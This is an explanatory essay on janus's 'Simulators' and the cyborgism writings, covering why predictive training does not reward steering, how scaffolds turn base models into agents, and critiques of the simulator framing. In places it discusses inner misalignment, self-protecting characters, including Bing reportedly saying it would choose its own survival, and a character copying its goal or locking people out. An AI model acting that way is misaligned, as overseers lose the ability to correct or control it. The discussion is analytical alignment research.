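# The "Simulators" essay and the cyborgism writers on agency in language-model agents

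## What does "Simulators" say a language model is, and why is it not an agent?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. On 2 September 2022, the pseudonymous author janus published *Simulators*, a long essay about what such a network is when it has been trained only to predict text. In it, janus argues that the network resembles a law of physics more than a mind with goals. Characters with goals appear in the text it produces, much as people appear in a universe that runs on physics, but the goals belong to the characters. Conjecture, the AI safety company where janus then worked, posted the essay about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) still uses the essay's vocabulary, describing the models as "high-capacity simulators of discourse" that lack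 unified beliefs or intentions.

### Prediction and the sampling loop

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model uses all the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the distribution it learns as p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ). During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in existing text. In janus's example, the sentence "The answer is a question" yields four predictions, starting with "The" as context and "answer" as the token to predict. The context always comes from the real text, even after a bad prediction. Engineers call this teacher forcing, and *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes it as the typical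 way to train these models.

The score is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) if it was one half. Suppose that after some context the text continues with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. A forecast of 0.7 for "yes" has an average loss of −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611 nats. A forecast of 0.9 has a smaller loss whenever "yes" comes, but a loss of 2.303 nats for each "no", so its average rises to 0.765. The average loss is lowest at 0.7, the true probability, because log-loss is a "proper scoring rule", one under which honest probabilities have the lowest expected loss. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce this loss over an enormous body of text. A network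 trained only in this way is a base model.

Generating text takes a separate program, which draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the prompt (the text supplied so far) and runs the model again. Repeating this step gives a rollout, which can go on indefinitely because each extended prompt can serve as the next input. Janus calls a predictive model used this way a simulator. Anything that appears in the text, such as a character, a conversation, a scene or a process, is a simulacrum.

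Janus traces the idea of generating text from a predictor to Claude Shannon's letter statistics of 1951. They say they played with small text-generating networks in the 2010s but didn't ask what would happen if prediction kept improving. GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI announced in 2020, led them to ask. They ran it mostly on open-ended processes, some of which stayed coherent over hundreds of pages.

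### Agents, oracles, genies and tools

Alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, developed before such models existed. The commenter Zack M. Davis traces its categories to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), "Oracles, Genies, Sovereigns, Tools"; janus's list has "agents" where Bostrom has "sovereigns". Scott Alexander, explaining the essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten in January 2023, illustrated three of the categories with the example of global warming. An agent with the goal of stopping it would act without further orders. A genie would send the coal industry an angry letter when told to, then wait. An oracle would answer if asked how best to stop it. janus uses "tool" for a system that does one specific task, such as Google Maps.

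GPT-3 did not fit the categories of genie, oracle or tool well. It is not a genie because, to a base model, a command is the opening of a document, and obeying the command is only one of the ways such a document might continue. Alexander shows it bungling a plain command to write a poem about trees. It is not an oracle because log-loss rewards a falsehood wherever a person would probably have written one, and a model that could only produce truths would be poor at fiction. Janus quotes a user who got the correct answer out of GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". It was a poor fit for a tool because nobody had optimised it for any of the many uses people found for it.

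GPT-3 could also act like an agent. Given a prompt about a smuggler with a dangerous cargo, it would work out the bribes and the visas. But another prompt would produce a character with the opposite aims, and a change of scene could remove the smuggler altogether. Janus cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who had compared GPT-3 to a chameleon, or to an engine that could drive many agents. The right prompt gets agent-like, oracle-like or genie-like behaviour, which makes it hard to classify the network itself as any one of these.

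### The law and the things that evolve under it

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics. The model is the law, the text so far is the state of the world, and the simulacra are what evolves. Physics applies everywhere and always, while a person or a rock is a local thing that changes according to it. If a person cares about something, it doesn't follow that physics does too. Janus also compares the model to the rule in Conway's Game of Life, which switches cells on a grid on and off. Small shapes called gliders move across the grid, but the rule is not a glider, just as GPT-3 is not one of its characters. In the discussion under *Simulators*, Joe Collman specified that one time step of this "physics" is the production and addition of a single token. He read the essay as making almost no claim about how the network arrives at that token, though people disputed at length whether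 the word "simulator" suggests otherwise.

"Simulators" uses an exam to illustrate the difference between a model and the simulacra it produces. When a student gets a question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the student, not to the laws of physics, because another student may get it right under the same laws. But people who asked GPT-3 a question once and got a bad answer concluded that the model lacked the knowledge. On janus's account, one simulacrum had failed, and a different prompt might have produced one that did better. As evidence, janus cites experiments in which changing only the prompt raised accuracy at sorting lists by 400%, and in which reordering the worked examples moved benchmark scores by up to 30%.

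Those figures are good evidence that a test measures a model together with a prompt, and so gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. They are weaker evidence about agency, because an agent whose performance depended on how people asked would produce similar numbers.

The analogy to physics is also inexact in places, as janus acknowledges. A student's knowledge is stored in the arrangement of matter in the brain, not in the laws of physics. In a language model, the weights correspond to the laws, yet they hold most of the facts, while the prompt may be a single line. Physics also acts on a complete state, whereas a prompt describes only part of a situation. A page of dialogue leaves open who is speaking and what they know, so the model has to treat it as partial evidence. *Heads or Tails* (2025), a formal treatment of the same vocabulary, defines a simulacrum as a likeness that appears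 to an observer, so the success of a simulation depends on the observer as well as the model.

### Why training does not reward steering

Here, an agent is a system well described as having goals and choosing actions to reach them. A policy is the trained network viewed as a rule that turns an input into an output. Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions by the reward they lead to, and theorists thinking of such systems could treat the policy and the agent as the same thing. Janus uses the mechanics of training to argue that the two are distinct in a base model.

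The training text exists before training begins. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares that prediction with the token already there. The program never samples from the predictions, so they cannot change the text that follows. Training therefore cannot favour predictions for their effects.

In the earlier example, suppose that the token after "yes" is perfectly predictable, while two tokens are equally likely after "no", giving a loss of 0.693 nats. The average loss on the second token is then 0.3 × 0.693 = 0.208 nats, whatever the model forecast for the first. Raising the forecast of "yes" to 0.9 adds 0.154 nats to the loss on the first token and leaves the second unchanged. Training on existing text therefore does not reward the model for steering towards text that is easier to predict, a property that a follow-up post by janus (2023), *How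 LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls consequence-blindness. If the model instead wrote the text itself and training scored it on how predictable the result was, writing "yes" every time would reduce the loss on the second token to zero, and training would reward such steering. Caspar Oesterheld gives an algebraic version of the point in a comment on the post.

Some systems are scored during training on samples they generate themselves. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images and is scored on whether a second network can distinguish them from real ones. Janus describes one that draws anime characters and always hides their hands, because that is easier than learning to draw them. A text generator trained this way might steer conversations away from topics that would reveal that its text is generated, and janus would be willing to call it an agent that wants to role-play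 accurately. Predictive training also aims at realistic output, but it gives the system no control over the samples that decide its score.

The missing incentive also means that next-token training doesn't correct mistakes that build up only when a model reads its own output, such as falling into a loop of repeated phrases. Janus made this point in an exchange with the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn. It made clear to Jermyn that the argument was about the model having no power over the next token during training, so that training doesn't select for attempts to influence it.

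### Any goal, at any level of skill

Janus concludes from this that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. The name comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If agents are predictable in principle, a good enough predictor can predict all of them, including incompetent ones, so a better predictor does not necessarily predict more competent agents. It can also predict things that aren't agents, such as the weather.

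The training text gives the thesis some support. People write for incompatible purposes and pursue them badly. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, don't serve anyone's goal. Where the context leaves the next token uncertain, log-loss favours a spread of probabilities, while an ideal agent pursuing a goal would take its best option. Janus concludes that neither the network nor its characters need become more effective agents as the loss falls. Training pushes towards accuracy, and in an accurate continuation an ambitious villain may well fail because of an oversight.

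Janus's claim that a predictor can surpass everyone whose behaviour it learned from is less secure. Janus's "supreme counterexample" to the opposite view was the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that had supposedly reached the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run the experiment on simulated robots replied that random data gave only 4% of the performance that expert data gave, and Janus promised a correction. This result undermines the main example of a predictor surpassing its demonstrators, but it does not affect the claim about the variety of goals.

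Janus also doubts that GPT is an agent with an unusual goal. The essay reports a remark by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that long use of GPT leads people to see an agent in it, one whose single concern is to play many roles. Janus compares this to calling physics an agent that cares only about evolving the universe correctly. An agent that valued accurate prediction ought to make text more predictable when it had the chance, improve itself, and resist anyone who would stop it predicting. These are cases of instrumental convergence, the tendency of almost any goal to make the same intermediate steps useful. Training gives a base model no reason to do any of these things, and janus had seen no sign of such an agent.

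After talking to Gwern, janus added a footnote with a more favourable reading of Gwern's view. Janus now thought it was closer to seeing physics as an agent that minimises free energy, and that it might imply that a model must learn the same kind of optimising cognition as agents to predict the world well. The essay does not address that possibility, because its argument from training concerns what the outputs are for, and a network could learn to search and plan internally purely to forecast well.

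### The limits janus puts on the claim

The essay's summary says GPT is a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that the trained model pursues what its training objective rewards and nothing else. The argument above concerns the objective, and a network could do well on that objective while pursuing something else. Janus told Jermyn that incentives are "not strict constraints on the model's computation" and that nobody understood models like GPT well enough to guarantee that they would stay indifferent to the effects of their output. A footnote adds that if such a model did form preferences about those effects, there is no particular reason to expect them to be about predicting text. The essay leaves open how to test for inner alignment. Its argument therefore removes one reason to expect a base model to be an agent, but doesn't show that it isn't one.

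Another footnote concerns whether next-token prediction is myopic, meaning that it scores each output by itself and not by what it leads to. Janus first describes it as myopic, then concedes that this "isn't strictly true". GPT models are transformers, in which the computation at each position can use results stored at earlier positions through a step called attention. When a later forecast is wrong, the correction passes back through attention and changes the earlier computation too. According to *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), each stored result therefore both encodes the forecast at its own position and prepares material for later ones.

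*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested how much transformers prepare for later tokens. It compared ordinary models with models trained with the gradients between positions cut, so that no position could learn to do work for a later one. On an artificial task that required advance work, the ordinary model reached an error of 0.003 in one setting and the cut model 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On natural language the difference was small. A model of GPT-2's smallest size had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the cut, against 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. Most of what helped later positions was a by-product of making the current prediction. In larger models, such as the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, preparation beyond this by-product was no longer negligible. Janus had found the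 same trend in informal tests at Conjecture on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but published no figures.

Rofin and colleagues have since traced the effect inside particular networks. In one that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, training to predict later moves helped the network learn to track squares that did not affect the next move.

So a base model does look ahead, and when capacity is short it will give up a little accuracy now for more accuracy later. This weakens the claim that the model is myopic, but not the argument that it doesn't steer the text. The later tokens are as fixed as the present one, so the model can gain by preparing for them but not by trying to change them.

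That defence works only if the training text does not depend on the model, and janus concedes in the 2023 post that this is less and less true. As language models produce more of the text in training sets, a model may be learning from writing that it or related models influenced, and it is then unclear what the model should predict about itself. Janus did not know how this affects the argument, in theory or in practice.

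Janus argues that a base model has no direct incentive to control its prompt, because it never writes any part of the prompt in training. A footnote adds that a simulated character might try to, "if they knew what was happening". In a rollout, everything a character says becomes part of the next prompt, so the character can influence the prompt in a way the network never could during training. By 2023 janus was reporting that larger base models often do produce text identifying itself as a language model's output, because generated text drifts away from anything in the training data. Matt Goldenberg, a commenter, doubted that this happened without prompting. Another commenter had seen it but could not share the outputs, and janus replied that many users of base models had noticed it and that a group of theirs was trying to measure it.

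## What do janus and the cyborgism writers say happens when a model is run as an agent?

In "Simulators", janus remarks that people who worry about what GPT can do are usually thinking of an algorithm that "calls GPT in an autoregressive loop repeatedly writing to some prompt-state", meaning the sampling loop, rather than the network itself. Carrying out a plan takes many calls to the network, and janus attributes what happens over those calls to simulacra. Janus does not mean this to be reassuring, and cites the pseudonymous writer Veedrac for the point that a model's outputs can have the effects of a deadly agent's actions even if the model doesn't care about consequences.

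A scaffold is an ordinary program that adds a second loop around the first. It sends the model a goal, a memory and a list of tools, carries out the action that the model writes, adds the result to the memory and calls the model again. AutoGPT, which made such programs famous in spring 2023, appeared a few weeks after *Cyborgism*, the February 2023 post in which janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis turned the ideas of "Simulators" into a research strategy. Neither "Simulators" nor *Cyborgism* discusses programs of this kind. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a guide that ukc10014 and Jozdien wrote with Dupuis in May 2023, mentions them in a footnote. It treats as an open question, or at least as outside its scope, whether a scaffold like AutoGPT could give real planning ability to models that were not trained as planners. Applying the distinction between simulator and simulacra to a scaffold is therefore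 mostly inference.

### One task with two goals

A history society with twelve members might use a scaffold built on a base model. A base model continues documents, so the scaffold starts every prompt with a description of a diligent secretary's work log, in which purposeful action is the likely continuation. The goal line follows the description: "Move the meeting to the evening when most members can come." The scaffold has tools to read the members' calendars, book a hall and send email. A second run changes only "most" to "fewest".

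| Step | Memory at the start | Model's output | Tool result | Model's output with the goal reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Read the calendars | Free on Monday: 4. Tuesday: 9. Thursday: 6 | Read the calendars |
| 2 | The numbers free each evening | Book the hall for Tuesday | Hall booked | Book the hall for Monday |
| 3 | The numbers and the booking | Email everyone: the meeting is on Tuesday | Email sent | Email everyone: the meeting is on Monday |

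The difference comes from the goal line, which the program stores and copies into each prompt. The weights encode how a secretary would serve either goal. The program only pastes text and runs tools, whichever goal it is given. This fits a remark in "Simulators" that the prompt is a major part of what specifies an agent, and that the network does not determine the prompt.

Later entries in the log also come to reflect the goal, though. If someone deleted the goal line after step 2, the memory would still show a hall booked for Tuesday, and an email announcing Tuesday would still be the most likely next entry. If someone reversed the goal line at that point, the log would describe a secretary who wants a small turnout and has booked the most popular evening, and it is hard to guess how the model would continue it. In a run of several hundred steps, the system's own notes may influence what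 it does more than the goal line does.

Reversing the goal line also doesn't distinguish an obedient agent from a simulator of obedient agents, since either could produce this table. A human secretary might carry out either instruction and still have goals of their own. A goal that survived the reversal would be more informative. If the system kept avoiding evenings when someone planned to switch it off, whatever the goal line, that preference would have to come from the weights or from another part of the prompt. Janus's argument from training gives no reason to expect such a preference in the weights of a base model.

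The scaffold also differs from an ordinary rollout because the secretary's numbers come from real calendars. A base model writing a story writes the calendars as well as the secretary, and can invent whatever numbers suit the plot. In janus's analogy with physics, the model's "law" governs the scaffold's secretary but not the environment that responds to the secretary's actions.

### A character with tools

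The pseudonymous writer Ozyrus had already designed a scaffold as a simulacrum in the post *ICA Simulacra*. The post was in circulation by early April 2023, but Ozyrus says the text was written about a year earlier, before "Simulators". ICA stands for identity, context and action. The identity is a written statement of the agent's goals and taboos, and the context is its current surroundings, such as a browser window. For action, small modules detect commands like "Click" or "Type" in the model's output and execute them. A database serves as memory. Every few hours the system would train the model further on its recent experience, which Ozyrus compares to sleep.

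Ozyrus thought there was a more than 90% chance that the first weak artificial general intelligence would have this design. He thought this was good news for alignment, because the agent's reasoning would pass through text that people could read and filter, and because the first such agents would be slow. A commenter was less optimistic because these agents are so easy to build. A single programmer can build one on top of someone else's model, and its abilities might jump when a stronger model or more tools become available.

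Ozyrus thought bad training data could corrupt an agent even if its written identity stated noble goals. The "sleep" step adds to that problem because the model would be learning from text that its own outputs had shaped. A goal that began in the prompt could then end up in the weights, and janus's argument that training gives the model no reason to steer would no longer apply.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (preprint May 2023; version in *Nature*, November 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds apply janus's vocabulary to base models that hold conversations. They argue that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". They say a dialogue system acts, but not on its own behalf, although a simulacrum can play a character who acts on their own behalf.

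Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to illustrate how loosely a model holds a role. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. It had never settled on one, and each answer had only narrowed the possibilities. Likewise, the character it plays remains a range of possible characters that the conversation gradually narrows. They add in a footnote that this is easy to overcome, for instance by having the system record an object in a hidden monologue. A scaffold's memory does much the same for a plan. Once the secretary's plan is in the notes, every later call starts from it, so the character is more definite than it would be in a bare rollout.

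Shanahan and colleagues write that tools make the distinction between playing an agent and being one look "a little moot". A character with access to email and a bank account can trick someone into sending real money, and learning that the swindler was only playing a role will be little comfort to the victim. They single out characters that protect themselves, because the training text contains many stories of AIs that turn on people to survive. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. It isn't obvious whether such a character would try to save the servers, the running process, the saved state of one conversation, or something else. Shanahan and colleagues restrict their account to base models and leave open whether it still holds after further training.

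### The four missing pieces

In early 2023, Kees and janus thought base models were relatively benign because they performed poorly as agents. *Cyborgism* defines an autonomous agent as an AI system that people can model well as having goals or preferences, and that deliberately selects actions to achieve them with limited human help. GPT lacked four things it would need to be such an agent.

The first gap was goal-directedness. An agent's path converges on an outcome and returns to it after a disturbance, whereas a rollout goes wherever text of that kind tends to go. The second was long-term coherence. GPT's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) was short, and everything it wrote became evidence about what sort of document it was continuing, so one wrong answer made further wrong answers more likely. The third was grounding in reality. A base model has no information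 about the current date, for example, unless the prompt supplies it. The fourth was robustness. Chance differences between samples compounded until the text no longer resembled anything in the training data, which made it hard to keep the model's behaviour within bounds.

A company that wants an automated worker will treat these as four faults to repair. Kees and janus argue that repairing them amounts to building a powerful autonomous agent, and that such agents will by default take control of the future from humanity. They were responding to OpenAI's plan to hand alignment research to AI assistants. They reason that the assistants will be useful only for narrow tasks until the repairs are done, and that by the time the assistants can transform research, an agent that threatens everyone will be close. Their argument depends heavily on that last step, for which they give no measurements.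 If assistants became very useful well before they became dangerous, OpenAI's plan would look much better.

Building a genie or an oracle doesn't avoid the problem. A genie needs all of an agent's skills, even though it waits for orders. An oracle has to try to answer correctly, break a question into parts and keep track of them, and know the current facts. Kees and janus therefore regard it as close to an agent in a box.

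Without any change to the weights, a scaffold can supply some direction through the goal line, some coherence through the memory, and some grounding through tool results. It can also add some robustness by checking each step and repeating the ones that fail. Small gains in per-step reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. A check that catches nine errors in ten and has the model redo the step correctly would raise the per-step rate from 99% to 99.9%. The real chance of success could be lower, since Kees and janus expect one mistake to lead to others, or higher, if the system can notice a failure later and recover.

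Kees and janus use the example of a missile to explain why useful systems tend to drift towards agency. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or the sights on the launcher, and it remains a tool. But wind and vibration limit how accurate these changes can make it. An onboard computer that corrects the course overcomes much of this limit, but the missile then does a little of the goal-seeking itself. The more of the goal-seeking the engineer gives to the missile, the more it becomes an agent.

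Kees and janus expect designers to deny that they have built an agent, perhaps because they used no reinforcement learning or because the system cannot act without approval. If the task involves doing what an agent would typically do, Kees and janus think the designer has likely "just built an agent in some novel way". That would apply to the history society's scaffold, whose base model has had no reinforcement learning. This presumption doesn't prove that a system is an agent, but it leaves the designer to show that it isn't, which seems right given how little anyone could verify about such a system in 2023.

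In "Simulators" the agents are characters in the text, but in the warning the agent is the missile together with its computer, and there is no text or character. A footnote to *Cyborgism* treats a person working with a model in the same way: "the system as a whole, Human + AI, functions as an agent." For the history society, the agent could be either the secretary in the log or the combination of program, model and tools. The plan belongs to the secretary, who cannot book a hall without the program. "Simulators" is unclear about which kind of thing is the agent, because its passage about the loop equates an algorithm that calls GPT with the simulacra in the text.

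Whether the agent is only a character or the whole system matters to anyone who wants to stop it. If it is only a character, changing the goal line or ending the log replaces it, and the network has no goal of its own that this would affect. If the agent is the whole system, its designer also has to consider whether it would let anyone change the line. A self-protecting character with a tool for editing files could copy its goal elsewhere or lock people out, which would make the goal hard to change even if it were a single line of plain text.

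### A person in place of the scaffold

Kees and janus propose instead leaving the base model as it is and having a person supply what it lacks. They call the combination a cyborg and the approach cyborgism, a word they credit to Connor Leahy of Conjecture. By their definition, human preferences alone direct a cyborg's work, and the person is "the only one steering".

Their main example of a tool for this is Loom, which janus built after months of using GPT-3 through the text game AI Dungeon. Loom generates several continuations of the same text and shows them together. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and generates again from there. Loom keeps all the branches in a tree so that the user can go back. Janus typically generates fewer than five continuations at a time, but sometimes more than a hundred, and usually chooses again within a paragraph. Janus writes very little of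 the text and controls it mostly by selecting continuations, which can favour a style, a correct argument or a turn in the story.

When a person chooses among branches, the variability that ruins a scaffold becomes an advantage. Suppose one continuation in a hundred contains a very good idea. A batch of five will include at least one only 5% of the time, but a batch of a hundred will do so 63% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of failure per step spoils 63% of hundred-step tasks. An agent has to get every step right, whereas the person needs one good branch and the judgement to recognise it. Janus almost always uses base models for this, partly because the method needs continuations that differ. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes how RLHF tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt alike.

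The evidence that this helps research was thin. Kees and janus admit that much of it is anecdotal, and janus reports that GPT-3 had not been "massively directly helpful" for their alignment work because it was too weak. They claim that it helped indirectly, because long hours with the model taught them how it behaves and led to the ideas in "Simulators".

One commenter on the post objected that the person would become the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only until the rest takes nearly all the time. If reading and choosing took two thirds of a researcher's hours, even an infinitely fast model would raise output by at most 50%. The commenter would have been very surprised by a gain that large. Another commenter accepted that full agents would win eventually, but thought it was still unclear how far people could get with steered models first.

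Kees and janus see a related danger in cyborgism itself. A Loom user's choices show how a human pursues goals, and people will always be tempted to collect those choices and automate the choosing. A program trained to pick branches as the user would could then run all night without the user, which would make the system a scaffold again rather than a cyborg.

### Whether the person stays in control

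Another commenter said the most fundamental objection to becoming a cyborg was that nobody knows how to tell whether the person keeps control of the combined system. Kees agreed that this was important and asked whether the problem was any worse for cyborgs than for other arrangements with a human in the loop. He conceded that he did not know how to tell either, but said that knowing "seems critical" to the whole point of the approach, which was to find systems in which the human stays fully in control, unlike delegation to an agent. The post lists a formal account of agency as work still to be done, because without one researchers might build a system in which the human isn't the source of agency and fail to notice.

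A rough calculation shows why it is hard to tell. Choosing one of five continuations supplies at most log₂ 5, or 2.3, bits of information. The small GPT-2-sized model that Wu and colleagues trained had a loss of 3.28 nats, or 4.7 bits, per token, so sampling a 100-token paragraph from a similar model involves roughly 470 bits of random choice. A better model would have a lower loss, but the user would still determine only a small fraction of the text. Most of what the user reads, and then thinks about, therefore comes from the model. The user may still be in control, just as a driver controls a car while supplying very little of its motion. Janus describes something similar from the months before Loom. They could steer the text wherever they wished, but they got out far more than they seemed to put in, and the nature of the control was "mysterious".

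Several readers doubted that the person is the only one steering. One, who supported the project, said the claim is false unless qualified, because some steering also happens inside the model's contributions, and simulacra sometimes appear to pursue goals. Another expected a failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine than like a set of goals that neither had before. *The Compleat Cybornaut* raises a similar possibility about delegated work. It describes a possible interface that would screen each instruction a researcher gives to an AI helper and ask for confirmation if the task looks agent-like. It adds that the interface might have to assess all the interactions together, because tasks that are harmless one by one could add up to agency that nobody planned.

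## Is "simulator" an accurate description of a language model?

Janus's argument that training doesn't reward steering requires only that the network learns to predict existing text. Calling the network a simulator adds a claim, and readers disagreed about what that claim was. Around the start of 2024, habryka reviewed the essay on LessWrong, the forum where janus had posted it, and called its core thesis wrong. To habryka, a simulator predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule repeatedly until it reaches the moment of interest. Habryka doubted that GPT works this way, because simulating the author doesn't help with much of the text GPT has to predict.

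### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Habryka's objection rests on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment theory. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list of hashes, each followed by the input that produced it. A hash function turns an input, such as a password, into a scrambled string of characters. Computing the hash is quick, but a good hash function leaves no practical shortcut from the hash back to the input. The person who made the list already had the inputs and only had to compute their hashes. A model processes the list from left to right, so it has to predict each input from its hash.

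Suppose the input to the hash is eight random lower-case letters and each letter is one token. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible inputs. A model that can't reverse the hash can do no better than give each letter a probability of 1/26, for a total loss of 8 × ln 26 = 26.1 nats. Simulating a person who types eight random letters gives the same loss, because that person could have typed any of the possible inputs. A model that could reverse the hash would have a loss close to zero. Training therefore rewards the ability to reverse the hash, which the person who typed the letters didn't have or need.

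Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to solve large problems of this kind, but he uses them to show that the training task keeps getting harder past the ability of the people who wrote the text. The results section of a scientific paper is a more ordinary example, since the researchers wrote down what happened and the model has to predict it. Human mistakes are another example, because an actress who correctly guesses which mistakes her character would make isn't necessarily as error-prone as the character.

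An experiment reported by janus supports this point. GPT-4's base model, given only the text of two forum comments, assigned the correct author a probability of about 92% for a comment by Gwern and 6% for one by the researcher Beth Barnes. Jacob Pfau replied that Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site. But even 6% is high when the author could be almost anyone, and Barnes didn't have to infer her own identity to write her comment.

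Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors". One reviewer objected that he draws this conclusion about the trained model from an argument about the training task. A network might meet a demanding prediction task partly by simulating people. The hash example shows only that simulating the author isn't enough.

Habryka thinks simulation is probably not the main thing a language model does. An actor in a historical film thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be difficult, and may solve a problem with modern knowledge and then work out how the character could have solved it. Much of that thinking isn't a simulation of the character. Habryka expects the same of language models, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the people they imitate.

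### Conclusions that readers drew

According to Habryka, readers had drawn three unwarranted conclusions from "Simulators". Some thought base models couldn't have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and the circumstances they are running in. Others thought models could never exceed human skill because they only simulate people. Still others thought developers could safely scale up existing designs indefinitely because the result would only be a more faithful simulation. Habryka said events had already refuted some of these conclusions, but wasn't sure whether the essay or its readers were at fault.

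The essay gives little support to the last two. Janus wrote that something able to predict everything is "more formidable than any demonstrator it predicts", which contradicts the idea that a simulator is limited to human skill. The prediction orthogonality thesis also gives no reason to think scaling is safe, because a better simulator can produce more capable villains. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who defended most of the essay, still put some probability on disaster from a hypothetical base model far larger than any that existed. As for situational awareness, a model that can identify a comment's author from its style might also recognise text that a language model wrote.

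However, janus's main example of a predictor surpassing its demonstrators, the Decision Transformer, was mistaken. The system predicts the next action in a record of behaviour, given the reward still to come, so a user can ask for a high reward, much as a GPT-3 user might ask for a very clever character. Scott Emmons corrected janus's claim about training on random behaviour, pointing out that the system's designers had tried random data only on a toy problem.

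Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) had run a harder test in *RvS*, using three simulated robots and a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The Decision Transformer averaged 3.9 after training on random data and 100.8 after training on data that included expert behaviour, which is the source of the 4% figure. Every method they compared did poorly after training on random data. The best, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates future rewards, reached only 10.1.

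Another result in the same paper is more favourable to janus. Emmons and colleagues trained a small network to predict random actions, given a situation that those actions later led to. When they gave it a goal, it succeeded in 96% of attempts to move a door with a robot arm, but in only 15% of attempts to turn a valve with a robot claw. A predictor trained on random actions can therefore achieve goals on some tasks, but the Decision Transformer results don't show that it can do so on hard ones.

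### A simulation in the text or inside the network

Charlie Steiner replied to habryka that the simulation is the text as it grows, with the network as its law of physics. On this reading, the network does not need to contain a miniature author or a miniature Earth. Joe Collman read the essay the same way.

Collman still disliked the wording and preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations". Calling it a simulator suggests that people know what the network is doing internally and that it will keep producing simulations. An inner-misaligned network might produce ordinary simulations for a long time and then stop.

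Davis was willing to drop the word "simulator". He agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward. In his view, training is curve fitting, and it was surprising how much a curve fitted to the internet captures about the world and reasoning. Habryka answered that many of the essay's sentences stop making sense without the idea of a process moving through time. Those sentences still make sense on Steiner and Collman's account, in which the process moves forward one token at a time.

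Another commenter thought a language model resembles GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for forecasting the weather. Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how each affects its neighbours. GraphCast instead uses regularities learned from past weather, which takes far less computation. The commenter warned that learned regularities can fail when a new factor starts to matter. Collman objected to calling even this kind of prediction a simulation when describing how a language model computes a single token, because readers would again imagine a small copy of the author inside the model.

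*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a stronger claim. It cites janus and states a "simulator hypothesis" that a text predictor "will simulate the causal processes underlying the text creation" if training optimises it strongly enough. It suggests that predicting a conversation may require simulating the thoughts behind it, and calls the model a simulator of the human mind and of the physical processes that led to the text. Habryka was therefore objecting to a view that people held, even if Steiner and Collman are right that janus didn't state it.

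The hash example doesn't quite refute the hypothesis. With unlimited computing power, a model could simulate 209 billion authors, each choosing a different input, and keep the one whose hash matched. Habryka accepts that a perfect simulation of the Earth, including the writing of the training text, could achieve perfect loss. But real networks have limited computing power, and training will favour any method that predicts equally well with less computation. For example, a network may learn to add two numbers directly, without simulating a person who adds them. Bereska and Gavves give no experiment showing that training favours simulation over such shortcuts.

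### Does the weaker claim predict anything?

Habryka next objected that the weaker claim is nearly empty. If a simulator is anything that takes one state to the next, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing itself, is one too. Steiner replied that AlphaZero can't take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves and keep playing in his style. AlphaZero's training pushes it towards winning moves, whereas predictive training teaches a model to continue many kinds of record.

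Shah offered a rule of thumb for base models. To predict what one will write, work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far, then ask what that process would write next. Habryka thought this only restated the training task. For an ideal predictor, habryka is right, as a standard identity of probability theory shows:

p(x | c) = Σₐ p(a | c) · p(x | c, a)

Here c is the text so far, x is the next token and a ranges over the possible authors. An ideal forecast is the average of what each author would write next, weighted by how likely that author is given the text. This holds however the network computes the forecast.

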